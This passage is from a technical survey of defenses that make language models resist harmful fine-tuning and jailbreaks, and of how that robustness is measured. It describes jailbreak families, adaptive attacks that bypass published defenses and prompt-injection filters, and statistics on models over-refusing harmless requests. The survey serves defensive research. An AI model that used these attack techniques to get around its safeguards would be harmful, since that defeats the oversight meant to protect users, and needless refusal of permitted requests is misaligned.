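| Booster | 9.6% | 8.1% to 13.5% | 92.3% |
| AntiDote | 7.4% | 5.1% to 9.8% | 92.7% |

AntiDote beats TAR by a wide margin but Booster by only about 2 points. Booster did slightly better on one of the ten models, Aya Expanse 8B, although Sanyal and colleagues write that AntiDote consistently has the fewest unsafe answers. In a separate test that fine-tuned the models on school mathematics, 8.8% of answers were unsafe with AntiDote and 6.5% with Booster.

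The paper also covers 52 attacks, including jailbreak prompts, manipulation of activations and direct changes to weights. It presents the results as a heatmap without averages for the prompts or the weight changes, so the two can't be compared numerically. Sanyal and colleagues report that AntiDote did especially well against role-play and optimized suffixes. Booster and TAR did slightly better than AntiDote against hypothetical framing and distracting instructions. The researchers suggest that these prompts keep the model's activations looking normal, which leaves AntiDote's training with little to respond to.

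### Choosing the fine-tuning data

A company that runs a fine-tuning service can defend its model by controlling which customer data it trains on. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *SEAL*, treat this as a two-level problem. The inner level fine-tunes the model on weighted customer data, and the outer level chooses the weights so that the result still fits a trusted safety dataset:

$$\min_{\omega}\; \frac1M\sum_{i=1}^{M} \ell\big(w^*(\omega);\,z_i^{\text{safe}}\big), \qquad w^*(\omega) = \arg\min_{w}\; \frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N} s_j(\omega)\,\ell(w;\,z_j).$$

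Here $z_j$ is a customer example and $s_j(\omega)$ is its weight. The weights are positive and add up to 1. The outer level changes the model in TAR and AntiDote, but in SEAL it changes only the scores $\omega$ of the training examples. The company then keeps the highest-scoring examples and fine-tunes on them as usual.

Solving the inner problem exactly for every choice of weights would be far too slow. SEAL instead trains two copies of the model side by side. One copy, $w$, trains on both the safety data and the weighted customer data, and the other, $\hat w$, trains only on the customer data. After drawing customer example $j$, SEAL updates the scores by

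$$\omega \leftarrow \omega - \alpha\,\big[\ell(w;z_j) - \ell(\hat w;z_j)\big]\,\nabla s_j(\omega).$$

Suppose a harmful example has a loss of 3 under $w$ and 1 under $\hat w$. The safety data has made this example harder to fit, so its weight goes down. An example that both copies fit equally well keeps its score.

To save memory, most of the experiments used a version without $\hat w$. It sets the second loss to zero, on the assumption that the model could fit every customer example almost perfectly. The update then lowers an example's score in proportion to its loss under $w$ alone, so a difficult harmless example can lose weight just as a harmful one does.

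Shen and colleagues tested SEAL on a dataset with 90,000 ordinary examples and 22,000 potentially unsafe ones, keeping 80% of the data. GPT-4 compared each fine-tuned model's answers with those of a model trained on the full dataset. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred the fine-tuned model's answers for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, where 50% means no difference.

| Method | Helpful and harmless dialogue | General instructions | Harmful requests |
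|---|---|---|---|
| Random 80% of the data | 50.8% | 50.8% | 56.3% |
| All the data plus a few safety examples | 58.0% | 54.2% | 64.5% |
| SEAL | 60.2% | 53.9% | 69.3% |
| SEAL plus a few safety examples | 67.2% | 53.9% | 77.3% |

SEAL clearly beats random selection here. Adding safety examples equal to only 2% to 3% of the dataset gives much of the same benefit without a second level of optimization. On another model, Merlinite-7B, this simpler method did slightly better than SEAL on harmful requests. The two methods also work well together.

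SEAL's advantage over random selection depends on how much data the company keeps. On Merlinite-7B, with a smaller model choosing the data, SEAL's average safety score was 16 to 19 points above the baseline when it kept 80%, compared with 5 points for random selection. When both kept 20%, SEAL gained about 14 points and random selection gained 15, though SEAL retained slightly more of the benefit of fine-tuning. Training on less customer data preserves safety by itself, and random selection avoids the 14 to 20 hours that SEAL spent training its selector.

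Xiao, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Bilevel Data Curation for LLM Fine-tuning*, extend SEAL and compare it mathematically with training on a mixture of both datasets. A mixture with share $\rho$ of customer data minimizes

$$\rho\,L_{\text{cust}}(w) + (1-\rho)\,L_{\text{safe}}(w).$$

Their proof assumes that the model is large enough to fit every customer example exactly, that no model can fit the whole customer dataset and also be optimal on the safety data, and that at least one customer example is compatible with safety. Let $a$ be the lowest customer loss among models that are optimal on the safety data. Let $b$ be the smallest increase in safety loss among models that fit all the customer data. A model that is optimal for safety costs the mixture at least $\rho a$, while fitting all the customer data costs $(1-\rho)b$ more than the lowest possible safety term. The mixture therefore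 gives up some safety whenever

$$\rho > \frac{b}{a+b}.$$

For example, with $a = 3$ and $b = 1$, this happens once customer data make up more than a quarter of the mixture. An exact solution of the two-level problem stays optimal on the safety data and puts all its weight on compatible customer examples. Training on the safety data alone would reach the same safety loss, but the second level also lets the model learn from some of the customer data.

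Xiao and colleagues also keep questions whose answers are harmful. Their method has the current model write new answers and gives more weight to those to which the model assigns a higher probability as training proceeds. In the safety experiment on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the loss on trusted data was 0.88 for an equal mixture, 0.85 for data selection and 0.82 for the version that rewrote answers to the lowest-ranked questions. The loss on the selected customer data fell more, from 1.25 with selection to 1.02 with rewriting, but a model may predict its own answers more easily even if they are no safer. These losses don't measure how often the model would comply with a harmful request.

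### Later tests of durability

Defenses against tampering often look stronger in their first evaluations than in later ones. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) re-examined TAR and RepNoise, which trains a model's activations on harmful text to resemble random noise. They found that small changes to the evaluation, even a different random seed, could overturn the original conclusions. They warn that such evaluations "can easily mislead audiences" about how durable a safeguard is, and recommend limiting claims to narrow, well-tested threat models.

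Tamirisa and colleagues traced part of the problem to a software library that ignored their choice of random seed. As a result, the test attacks processed data in the same orders as the simulated attacks used in training, a subtle form of leakage. After they fixed this, TAR's resistance was consistent for 500 steps of fine-tuning but varied between runs by step 1,000.

*A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) tested six defenses against an attacker who continues training the model. The tests covered four open models, with three attack settings for each, and scored the harmfulness of the answers from 0 to 1. In all 72 runs the model ended up more harmful than at release, by 0.372 on average. In the strongest attack setting on Llama-3.1-8B, the defended models finished between 0.515 and 0.527 and the undefended one at 0.528.

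The defenses worked better in a few cases. One defense, VAA, kept harmfulness below 0.07 on Zephyr throughout, but the defended model started with much lower general ability than the undefended one (0.425 against 0.664). In some other runs, harmfulness rose only as the model became less capable, which makes the resulting model less useful to an attacker. Each run used a single random seed, and all used the same harmful dataset.

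A short inner step helps explain why the protection wears off. Booster, one of the six defenses, penalizes the drop in harmful loss after one simulated step:

$$L_H(w) - L_H\big(w - a\,g_H(w)\big) \;\approx\; a\,\|g_H(w)\|^2.$$

The penalty is close to zero wherever the harmful loss is nearly flat, however small the flat region is. An attacker who keeps training may therefore reach a region where the harmful loss falls quickly. This also makes AntiDote's comparison with Booster less reassuring, because both methods did well against a fixed amount of fine-tuning on mostly harmless data.

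Zloczower and colleagues argue that all fifteen defenses in their survey, including TAR and AntiDote, prepare models for a limited attacker, but they did not test these two.

### Does resistance to tampering carry over to prompts?

There is a mathematical reason to expect some transfer. Suppose a jailbreak shifts the output of one layer by a vector $v$. If the layer has weight matrix $W$ and receives activations $h$ for the plain request, a change in its weights can produce the same shift:

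$$\Delta W = \frac{v\,h^\top}{\|h\|^2}, \qquad (W + \Delta W)\,h = Wh + v.$$

This $\Delta W$ has rank one, so even the smallest low-rank adapter can represent it. A model that kept refusing under every such weight change would also do so under every such activation shift. AntiDote makes a new adapter for each prompt and is therefore quite close to latent adversarial training, which improved resistance to real jailbreaks.

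The argument covers only one layer and one token position, so, like the argument for latent adversarial training, it fits long jailbreaks poorly. Training also covers only a small part of the possible weight changes. TAR's simulated attacks are further from jailbreaks than AntiDote's, because each is a single weight change that has to work across many requests.

In the most direct measurement, TAR reduced jailbreak success after tampering from 72.5% to 63.9% but raised it before tampering from 14.7% to 31.4%. RR had the lowest jailbreak success before tampering and the highest after it, so resistance to prompts didn't bring resistance to tampering either. TAR's unlearning experiments tested models on plain multiple-choice questions before tampering, so they provide no evidence about jailbreaks. However, Qi, Wei and colleagues found that the first released version was vulnerable to certain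 prompts. Tamirisa and colleagues attributed this to dangerous content in the data meant to preserve general ability, and the vulnerability disappeared when they cleaned the data and retrained.

For the other methods, nobody has published the numbers needed to answer the question. AntiDote's good results against role-play and suffixes suggest that some transfer is possible, but the paper doesn't report a separate success rate for prompts or a comparison with a defender trained on the same data without the hypernetwork. The main SEAL experiments and those of Xiao and colleagues include no jailbreaks. Zloczower and colleagues measured harmfulness on ordinary harmful requests, at release and during the attack.

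Vulnerability to jailbreak prompts matters even when the main concern is released weights. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* argues that people who host a model themselves may not need to change its weights, because manipulating its prompts or activations takes far fewer resources. Almost a third of the jailbreak prompts worked on the refusal version of TAR without any tampering.

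## How robustness to unseen attacks is measured

Most success rates in the earlier sections come from a fixed list of attacks, one automatic judge and often a single trained model. Changing any of these can change a success rate by more than the difference between methods. The choice of attacks comes first because it determines whether a test measures robustness to unseen attacks.

### Four levels of test

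The table ranks the usual tests from weakest to strongest.

| Test | What a low success rate establishes | Why the model may still be vulnerable |
|---|---|---|
| New requests in known wrappers | Refusals carry over to new topics | A new technique may work |
| A held-out attack family | Refusals carry over to a technique the developer left out | The starting model may have trained on that technique before |
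| Attacks published after training | Refusals carry over to attacks nobody could have trained on | Nobody designed these attacks for this model |
| Adaptive attacks | The model withstood a particular attacker with a particular budget | A better attacker may succeed |

The 850 suffix prompts in *Beyond AUROC* belong in the first row. That evaluation also ran the same requests without the suffix, which separates the effect of the suffix from the effect of the request. It reused published suffixes without optimizing them again, so it is a weak test even of suffix attacks.

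For the third row, evaluators need a steady supply of recent attacks, because small or old collections miss newer techniques. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) turns attack papers into working code and runs that code on ten models. Of the 30 attacks it reproduced, 20 succeeded at least half the time on six or more of the models. But a recent publication date doesn't guarantee that an attack is unseen, since a new paper may repackage a trick the model has already trained on.

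### The MLCommons benchmark

The MLCommons jailbreak benchmark uses known techniques, and outsiders can't tell which ones the eight tested models were trained on. Any of its attacks could therefore fall in any of the first three rows. The benchmark covers only single prompts, and no attacker adjusts to the model's replies. MLCommons keeps the prompts and the list of attacks private so that developers can't train on them.

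Its main strength is that it sends every request twice, once plainly and once inside a jailbreak, and scores both replies in the same way. Comparing the two scores shows how much the jailbreak changed the models' answers. Jailbreaks raised the rate of unsafe answers to requests about violent crime from 1.56% to 16.67%, but the rate for requests for sexual content fell slightly, from 20.31% to 17.67%.

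Role-play and template attacks had the highest average success rate (35.7%), followed by attacks that ask for the answer in a structured format (32.8%). Encoding attacks, direct overrides and small changes to the text all fell between 12.0% and 14.9%. Maple and colleagues point out that a model may resist an encoded request because it can't decode it. The three models that did better under attack than on plain requests may also have misread the prompts rather than recognized the wrappers, or the judge may have failed to decode their answers.

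Testing a model on harmless requests in the same wrappers, such as Base64 encoding, would help to show why it doesn't comply with harmful ones. A model that can't read Base64 will also fail to answer a harmless question written in it, and a model that has learned to reject the wrapper will refuse that question.

### Leaving out one family at a time

A two-level method needs at least the second kind of test. With the five families from the earlier grid (role-play, encoding, suffixes, past tense and persuasion), a sound protocol would go like this:

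1. Set one family aside for testing, such as persuasion, and a second for validation, such as past tense.
2. Train on the other three families with a range of settings, using them in both levels. Choose the inner step size, the weight of the outer loss and the stopping point on the validation family.
3. Retrain with the chosen settings under several random seeds. The seed should change the order of the data and the assignment of families to the two levels.
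4. Test each model on the held-out family, on the same requests without the wrapper, and on harmless requests with it.
5. Return the family to the pool and repeat the whole process with the next one, including the choice of settings.

Keeping the held-out family out of validation is easy to get wrong, because settings tuned on past-tense attacks can't be reused when past tense becomes the test family. The experiment in *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* kept each held-out family out of both training and validation. It also split its harmless prompts 70/20/10 between training, validation and testing, so it measured the detector's false-alarm rate on unseen prompts.

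With ten candidate settings and three final seeds, the protocol takes 5 × 10 + 5 × 3 = 65 training runs. Low-rank adapters make that feasible for a mid-sized model, but the protocol produces only five comparisons between methods, one per family. If two methods were equally good and the comparisons were independent, a given method would win all five about once in 32 experiments. Papers should report each family's results separately, because a good average can hide complete failure on one.

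Results on harmless requests should also be reported separately from results on attacks. In *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested OPSA, which trains a model on its own answers to match a copy of itself that has been told to be safe. They compared it with ThinkSafe, which fine-tunes a model on safe answers it wrote in advance. On Qwen3-1.7B, the average rate of harmful answers was 3.9% with OPSA and 13.8% with ThinkSafe, but OPSA refused more of the harmless WildJailbreak requests that resemble harmful ones (20.8%, compared with 7.6%). OPSA still had the higher combined safety score (92.9, compared with 89.9) because the score averages three measures of harm with two of over-refusal. On the other four models, OPSA refused fewer of these harmless requests than ThinkSafe did.

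### One attempt or many

An attacker can usually try again. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 20 attempts works is

$$1-(1-0.05)^{20} \approx 0.64.$$

The same 5% average success rate can mean very different risks when attempts aren't independent. If every attempt works on the same one request in 20 and never on the others, making 20 attempts per request still works on only 5% of requests. But if each request is vulnerable to exactly one of 20 templates, trying all 20 works on every request.

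The choice of measure can also hide or exaggerate an improvement. Halving an attack's success rate per attempt from 5% to 2.5% lowers the chance that at least one of 20 attempts succeeds from 64% to 40%, but halving it from 50% to 25% leaves that chance above 99%. Fu and colleagues reported both measures for human-written jailbreaks. The figures below show the change from ThinkSafe to OPSA.

| Model | Average success per attempt | Requests broken at least once |
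|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 1.4% → 0.7% | 90.6% → 61.6% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 21.5% → 12.6% | 100% → 100% |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | 26.1% → 31.5% | 100% → 96.9% |

On Qwen3-8B, the average changes by less than one point, while the share of requests that at least one jailbreak could break drops by 29 points. On R1-Distill-1.5B, the two measures move in opposite directions. A paper should report both measures and the number of attempts, since the share can be compared only when the number of attempts is the same.

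Repeating the same prompt can change the outcome too. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, sampled ten answers to each of 10,329 jailbreak prompts from 20 open models. A judge scored each answer from 0 (safe or irrelevant) to 1 (fully helpful and harmful). The paper uses the mean of the ten scores to measure how strongly a jailbreak disables the safeguards and the maximum to measure whether it can succeed at all. Angell and colleagues argue that a single answer is not enough for a reliable evaluation, and a test that samples only one can record a working jailbreak as a failure. Setting the sampling temperature to zero doesn't fully solve the problem, since some hosted models still give different answers to the same prompt.

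### Disagreement between judges

*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compares six automatic judges with human labels on two datasets. Five of the judges ran on the same language model, so differences among them come mainly from their methods. On the dataset that includes refusals, the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, ranged from 81.2% for JailbreakBench's judge to 92.5% for JADES. JADES breaks a harmful request into smaller questions and checks how well the answer covers each one. JADES and that dataset were built by the same researchers, but JADES also came first on the other dataset.

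The second dataset contains 330 answers that aren't outright refusals, 73 of which human annotators labelled as successful jailbreaks. Mu's figures imply that JailbreakBench's judge counted about 85 successes, 30 of them wrongly, and that JADES counted about 77, 10 of them wrongly. The totals are more accurate than the individual verdicts because each judge's missed successes partly offset its false ones.

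A judge's errors offset each other much less when a model is robust. Suppose a trained model gives 1,000 answers that aren't outright refusals, and 20 of them are harmful. At the same error rates, JailbreakBench's judge would count about 130 successes and JADES about 57. Two papers using these judges could report different success rates for the same model, and both rates would be far too high.

Repeated attempts make at least one false positive more likely. On the dataset with refusals, JADES wrongly counted 5.8% of failed attacks as successes. If its errors were independent, 20 failed attempts on one request would produce at least one false success about 70% of the time. Judges probably repeat some errors on similar answers, which would lower that figure, but a person should still check the reported successes when a result uses the best of many attempts.

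A judge's accuracy on one set of answers may not hold for another. HarmBench's judge agreed with people on 88.3% of answers in Mu's first dataset and on 82.0% in a small study in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026). *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that judges with high validation scores can become unreliable on answers to adversarial prompts, and that the effect depends on the combination of attack and model. This complicates any comparison of defenses, because training changes how a model writes its answers, so the judge may make different errors before and after training.

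The MLCommons benchmark shows how hard it is to correct for such errors. On a set of human-labelled responses, its judge missed 16.4% of the unsafe ones and wrongly flagged 37.9% of the safe ones. If those rates applied to the whole benchmark, it would report at least 37.9% unsafe responses, yet it reported 18.65% under attack. The judge must wrongly flag a smaller share of the safe responses in the rest of the benchmark, so the measured error rates can't be used to adjust the results.

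### Variation between training runs

Two models trained in the same way can also differ by chance in which jailbreaks work on them. In October 2026, Chang, Kuo and colleagues measured this in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, using 150 models of 1 billion weights each. The models came from three pretraining runs on each of 25 datasets, with two separate runs of the same safety training for each pretrained model. Each model answered each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times. For every pair of models, Chang and colleagues correlated the two models' non-refusal rates across the prompts, correcting for sampling noise. A correlation of 1 means that the same prompts work on both models to the same relative degree.

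The last two rows come from a separate experiment, in which the safety data was replaced with the same amount of other public safety data. That experiment compared models pretrained on one of the 25 datasets.

| What differs between the two models | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Order of the training examples after pretraining | 0.984 |
| Pretraining run | 0.811 |
| Pretraining run and pretraining data | 0.779 |
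| Safety data | 0.558 |
| Safety data and pretraining run | 0.470 |

Which jailbreaks worked depended most on the safety data, by a wide margin, then on the pretraining run, and least on the pretraining data. The two sets of safety data contained the same number of refusals of harmful requests, so even changing the source and mix of examples can expose different weaknesses. This is encouraging for efforts to improve refusals through training, but a new method that stops some old jailbreaks may also make others work. Testing it only on jailbreaks that worked on the earlier model will therefore make it look better than it is.

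Repeating a run with the same seed doesn't reproduce it either. Chang and colleagues pretrained one of the models twice more from its original seed, and the new models correlated at only 0.844 with the original and with each other. Tiny differences in how GPUs carry out the calculations changed which jailbreaks worked.

Average success rates vary too. The standard deviation was 2.7 percentage points between pretraining runs and 2.1 between rounds of safety training that differed only in the order of examples. When Chang and colleagues compared two pretraining datasets using one model trained on each, their ranking contradicted the averages of six models per dataset 23.4% of the time.

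Most papers on refusal training compare methods on the same starting model, which removes much of the variation from pretraining but not the variation from refusal training. With one run per method, the difference between two success rates has a standard error of about $2.1\sqrt2 \approx 3.0$ points, so a gap of less than about 6 points could easily be due to chance. With three runs per method, that threshold falls to about 3.4 points. These figures come from small models, and a two-level method adds more randomness when it assigns attack families to the levels.

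Repeating training on one base model doesn't show that a method works on others. Training two base models once each gave a more accurate estimate of the average across pretraining runs than training one base model four times (an error of 2.43 points against 2.93). A single run can still show that attack success fell from 70% to 10%, but it can't rank two methods that differ by a few points.

The choice of judge also affects these conclusions. The average success rate was 52.8% according to WildGuard, the study's main judge, but a human audit lowered the estimate to 27.8%. With a different judge, the base model explained more of the variation in average success rates than the pretraining data did, reversing the main result.

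### Adaptive attacks

The strongest attack often differs between models. In Chang and colleagues' experiment, the best of 91 jailbreak templates was the same for both models in 67% of pairs that differed only in the order of later training, and in 27% of pairs that differed in the pretraining run. A fixed list of attacks therefore tests some models harder than others. An adaptive attacker instead studies the model and its defense and keeps adjusting the attack.

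Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, attacked 12 published defenses in this way. Some were meant to stop jailbreaks, and others prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model reads, such as an email. The researchers used gradients, reinforcement learning, a search program that rewrites promising prompts, and a contest with more than 500 people. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12 defenses, although the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of them.

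One of the 12 defenses was Circuit Breakers, the method behind the RR models in earlier sections. In Tamirisa and colleagues' tests, 1.4% of a fixed set of jailbreaks worked on RR, but Nasr and colleagues' attacker, trained with reinforcement learning, had a 100% success rate against Circuit Breakers on HarmBench requests. PIGuard, the most resistant of the filters, still let through 71% of adaptive prompt injections. On a selected set of cases, the search program succeeded 69% of the time, and the human contestants, taken together, succeeded every time. Nasr and colleagues checked the successful attacks by hand because an attacker that optimizes against an automatic judge can learn to get failed attacks scored as successes.

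None of the 12 defenses used a two-level objective to train a model's refusals. The closest was Data Sentinel, a prompt-injection detector fine-tuned with a min-max objective, and the attack bypassed it in every case. Its successful prompts redefined the model's task instead of telling the model to abandon it, and the search used in training had probably produced few prompts of that kind. Another defense, RPO, optimizes a protective prompt against generated attacks without changing the model's weights. An adaptive attack beat it 98% of the time. (MetaSecAlign, also among the 12, takes its name from the company Meta and has no connection to meta-learning.)

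Nasr and colleagues do see a case for searching for attacks during training. In image recognition, only adversarial training that does this has held up against adaptive attacks, and only against the kinds of attack the search covered. The attacker-defender loop described earlier gives some support for doing the same with language models, since two rounds of training made its defender harder to break with an adaptive attack.

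A good adaptive test of a two-level method should look for attacks that its inner level couldn't have produced. For example, the attacker might search for fluent prompts if the model was trained on generated suffixes, or optimize text through the released weights if it was trained on perturbed activations. Attackers without access to the weights can still adapt. Angell and colleagues trained one model to imitate another's answers to harmless prompts, and jailbreaks optimized on the imitation then worked better on the original.

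Measured robustness depends as much on the attacker's query budget as on the attack technique. With its usual settings, GCG makes about 256,000 queries to find one 20-token suffix, and a weak defense may look strong if the attacker stops after a small fraction of that. If every defense eventually fails, the final attack success rate can't rank them, but success rates at several budgets can show whether one defense takes more queries to break.

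## Comparison with training that has a single level

New two-level methods, such as META-IR by Miraj and colleagues, usually come with new training data, so an improvement over older models doesn't show whether the second level helped. A fair test gives single-level training the same data and the same amount of tuning, as image recognition researchers did for MLDG in 2020. For refusals, most of the evidence shows only how much single-level training improves with better data.

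### MLDG against pooled training on images

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared MLDG and seven other domain-generalization methods with pooled training on seven image datasets. In each dataset, they hid one domain, such as sketches, trained on the rest, and measured accuracy on the hidden one, repeating this for every domain. They tried 20 random combinations of settings for each method and hidden domain. They ran the whole study three times with new random choices, training 45,900 networks in total.

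A developer still has to pick one of the 20 combinations, and the result depends on the selection rule. The table gives average accuracy on hidden domains under three such rules.

| Data used to choose the settings | Pooled training | MLDG | Best of the other seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spare examples from the training domains | 67.0% | 66.8% | 67.2% |
| Each training domain, left out in turn | 63.8% | 64.2% | 64.7% |
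| The hidden domain itself | 68.9% | 69.1% | 69.4% |

On average across datasets, MLDG and pooled training never differ by more than 0.4 points, and no method beats pooled training by a full point. MLDG did slightly better on DomainNet, the largest dataset, by 0.6 to 1.3 points under all three rules for choosing settings, but slightly worse under all three on PACS, a dataset of photos, paintings, cartoons and sketches. Choosing settings on the hidden domain isn't a fair test, but it shows how much results could improve with better selection.

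The pooled baseline also beat the best published results on four standard datasets. On PACS it reached 85.7%, compared with 84.5% for the best earlier method. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz attribute this mainly to a larger network, stronger data augmentation and careful tuning. Some earlier methods may therefore have looked good because researchers compared them with weak baselines. However, those methods might also improve with a larger network and more tuning.

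Choosing settings by leaving out whole domains did worse than using spare examples from the training domains, though it seems the natural choice for a method meant to handle new domains. The drop for pooled training was 3.2 points, about four fifths of which came from one artificial dataset of handwritten digits, in which the link between color and label changes from domain to domain. Holding out an attack family for validation is still sensible when the goal is to resist new families, but it won't necessarily find the best settings.

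These experiments show that a plausible two-level objective can fail to beat a good baseline, but they used image classifiers, so they don't settle the question for language models. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also suggest improving generalization through data augmentation, which they describe as a way of removing features. For example, a network trained on randomly recolored images can't rely on color. A developer could do something similar for refusals by varying how harmful requests are disguised in the training data.

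### Adding more kinds of attack

Cao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoned Safety Alignment*, compared training on one source of jailbreaks with training on several. Their dataset, ReSA, trains a model to use a format called Answer-Then-Check. Harm that is disguised in a request is often plain in the answer, so the model first summarizes, in a hidden block of text, the answer it would naturally give. It then checks that summary against a safety policy before replying or refusing.

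One version of the model trained on about 63,000 examples from WildJailbreak. The full version added about 17,000 prompts, slightly more than half of them harmless, made with three attack tools: PAIR, a persuasion attack, and a program that mutates handwritten templates. Cao and colleagues then tested both versions on attacks that neither had trained on. TAP searches through a tree of refined prompts, ReNeLLM rewrites a request and nests it in another task, and DeepInception hides it inside layers of fiction. These are the attack success rates for Qwen2.5-7B, with Llama Guard as the judge:

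| Training | Examples | TAP | ReNeLLM | DeepInception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 83.1% | 91.4% | 62.9% |
| WildJailbreak, ordinary answers | 262,000 | 59.4% | 45.1% | 4.8% |
| WildJailbreak, Answer-Then-Check | 63,000 | 25.6% | 26.2% | 2.2% |
| Four sources, Answer-Then-Check | 80,000 | 14.4% | 15.3% | 1.9% |

The extra sources cut the success of TAP and ReNeLLM by more than 40%. The full version also had 27% more data, so the comparison isn't matched. But variety probably matters more than quantity here, since in a shorter set of tests, a model trained on only 500 examples from the full dataset did about as well as one trained on all of it. ReNeLLM is the better test of transfer, because TAP and PAIR both use an attacking model to refine a prompt. Changing the answer format made a bigger difference than adding sources, cutting TAP's success from 59.4% to 25.6% with a quarter as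 many examples.

### How new is a new jailbreak?

Training on some attacks may help against others because the attacks share techniques. Dabas, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Déjà Vu*, propose that new jailbreaks mostly recombine old tricks, which they call skills. They used language models to extract skills from 32 attack papers published over two years. One skill, making a harmful request look like academic work, appears both in persuasion attacks and in AutoDAN-Turbo, an automated attack.

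The project page for *Adversarial Déjà Vu* gives a total of 16,901 extracted skills, which the researchers compressed into a dictionary of about 397 basic ones. Sparse dictionary learning of this kind represents a skill as a vector $s$ and approximates it with a few dictionary entries $d_k$:

$$s \approx \sum_{k} a_k d_k, \qquad \text{with most } a_k = 0.$$

The researchers built the dictionary from attacks published before August 15, 2024, and used it to explain skills from later attacks. On average, five to seven entries were enough to reconstruct a later skill. The explanations improved as the dictionary covered more attacks, but the improvement eventually levelled off. The researchers take this as a sign that new attacks are becoming less novel.

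That conclusion depends on how strictly one judges the explanations. With 397 entries to choose from, some blend of six may resemble a trick that is new in an important way. The levelling off could also reflect the limits of the dictionary or the scoring. Since all the papers appeared within two years, they can't show whether a later change in how people use models will produce new skills.

Dabas and colleagues use the dictionary for single-level training. Their method, Adversarial Skill Compositional Training (ASCoT), rewrites harmful requests with combinations of skills, such as asking for executable code while claiming authority. They report that it made Llama-3.1-8B and Zephyr-7B substantially more robust to unseen attacks, including multi-turn attacks, while keeping over-refusal low. The trained open model also beat OpenAI's o4-mini on most attack families at a similar over-refusal rate.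 Covering more skills helped in a way that adding data alone did not, and training on deeper combinations helped against more complex attacks.

If most new jailbreaks reuse old skills, a recently published attack or one from a newly named family may still use familiar skills. To train for transfer to new skills, a developer would have to keep each skill entirely in $S$ or entirely in $T$.

When future attacks recombine familiar skills, pooled training has a good chance of covering them, so a second level would add less. But 397 skills make 78,606 pairs and more than 10 million groups of three, so training can cover only a sample of these combinations. A two-level objective could put some combinations in $S$ and others in $T$ to train the model to extend refusals to new combinations.

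### The same wrappers on harmless requests

A model trained on many attacks can still learn to refuse requests because of their disguise instead of their harm. *Refusing Intent, Not Form* (Wu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with Wrapper-Based Intent-Form Augmentation (WIFA). WIFA applies the same seven kinds of wrapper to 250 harmful and 500 harmless requests, so the wrapper no longer predicts whether the model should refuse. Adding two unwrapped copies of each harmful request gives 5,750 training examples.

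The training answer to a wrapped request first restates the original request without the wrapper, in a marked block called the intent analysis. It then repeats the starting model's response to the plain request, which is a refusal if the request is harmful. Neither part needs a stronger model as a teacher.

Wu and colleagues tested the parts of this recipe on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The first column of results shows the share of harmful requests refused, averaged over five rewritten versions of the SORRY-Bench benchmark. The second shows the share refused from a hard set of harmless requests.

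| Training data | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.1% | 25.7% |
| Harmful requests only | 38.7% | 65.6% |
| With plain harmless requests | 40.8% | 72.7% |
| With wrapped harmless requests | 43.6% | 76.0% |
| With plain harmless requests and intent analysis | 47.5% | 52.9% |
| With wrapped harmless requests and intent analysis | 63.6% | 69.7% |

Compared with the version that uses plain harmless requests, wrapping those requests raises the safety score by 2.8 points, adding intent analysis raises it by 6.7, and doing both raises it by 22.8. Wrapping the harmless requests stops the model from relying on the wrapper, and intent analysis trains it to rely on the restated request instead. However, the full method refuses 69.7% of the harmless test requests, nearly three times as many as the original model.

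The result also depends on the ratio of harmless to harmful examples, which is about 1.56 in the full method. The safety score was 60.3% at a ratio of 1.50 but 48.0% at 2.00. The large gain on Qwen did not carry over to Llama-3.1-8B, where ordinary refusal training refused 53.5% of the harmful requests and WIFA only 41.8%, although ordinary training also refused more of the harmless ones (75.4% against 67.4%).

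Wu and colleagues developed two alternative ways to reduce over-refusal. WIFA-Boost adds a second round of fine-tuning, with the wrapped harmful requests and the harmless requests in their plain form. On Qwen it keeps the safety score at 63.7% and lowers over-refusal to 56.0%. The order of the two rounds matters a great deal:

| Order of training | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
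|---|---|---|
| WIFA data, then plain harmless data | 63.7% | 56.0% |
| Both datasets mixed together | 54.0% | 46.8% |
| Plain harmless data, then WIFA data | 22.2% | 31.3% |

All three versions use the same examples the same number of times. Changing only their order moved the safety score by more than 40 points, so a fair test of a two-level method, especially first-order MLDG or Reptile, has to control for data order.

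The alternative, Anchored Group-Consistent Refusal Training (A-GCRT), adds a penalty to training on the WIFA data. Let $s(x)$ be the model's highest score for a word that begins a refusal minus its highest score for a word that begins an answer, measured just after the intent analysis. For three wrapped versions $x_1, x_2, x_3$ of one request, with average score $\bar s$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} + \lambda\Big(\mathrm{Var}\big[s(x_1),s(x_2),s(x_3)\big] + \gamma\,\max(0,\; m - z\bar s)\Big),$$

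where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}$ is the ordinary fine-tuning loss and $z$ is 1 for a harmful request and $-1$ for a harmless one. The variance term pushes the three scores together, and the last term pushes their average to the correct side of zero by at least the margin $m$. For example, if a harmful request scores 6, 5 and $-2$ under three wrappers, the variance is 12.7. The average is 3, so a margin of 5 adds a further penalty of $2\gamma$.

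A-GCRT lowered over-refusal on Qwen to 17.4%, below the original model's 25.7%, with a safety score of 46.7%. It needed both terms to do this, since over-refusal stayed at 74.5% with the variance term alone and was 48.7% with the margin term alone. Raising the margin from 5 to 7.5 also increased over-refusal to 49.4%. On Llama and Mistral, however, A-GCRT raised over-refusal by 8 and 12 points.

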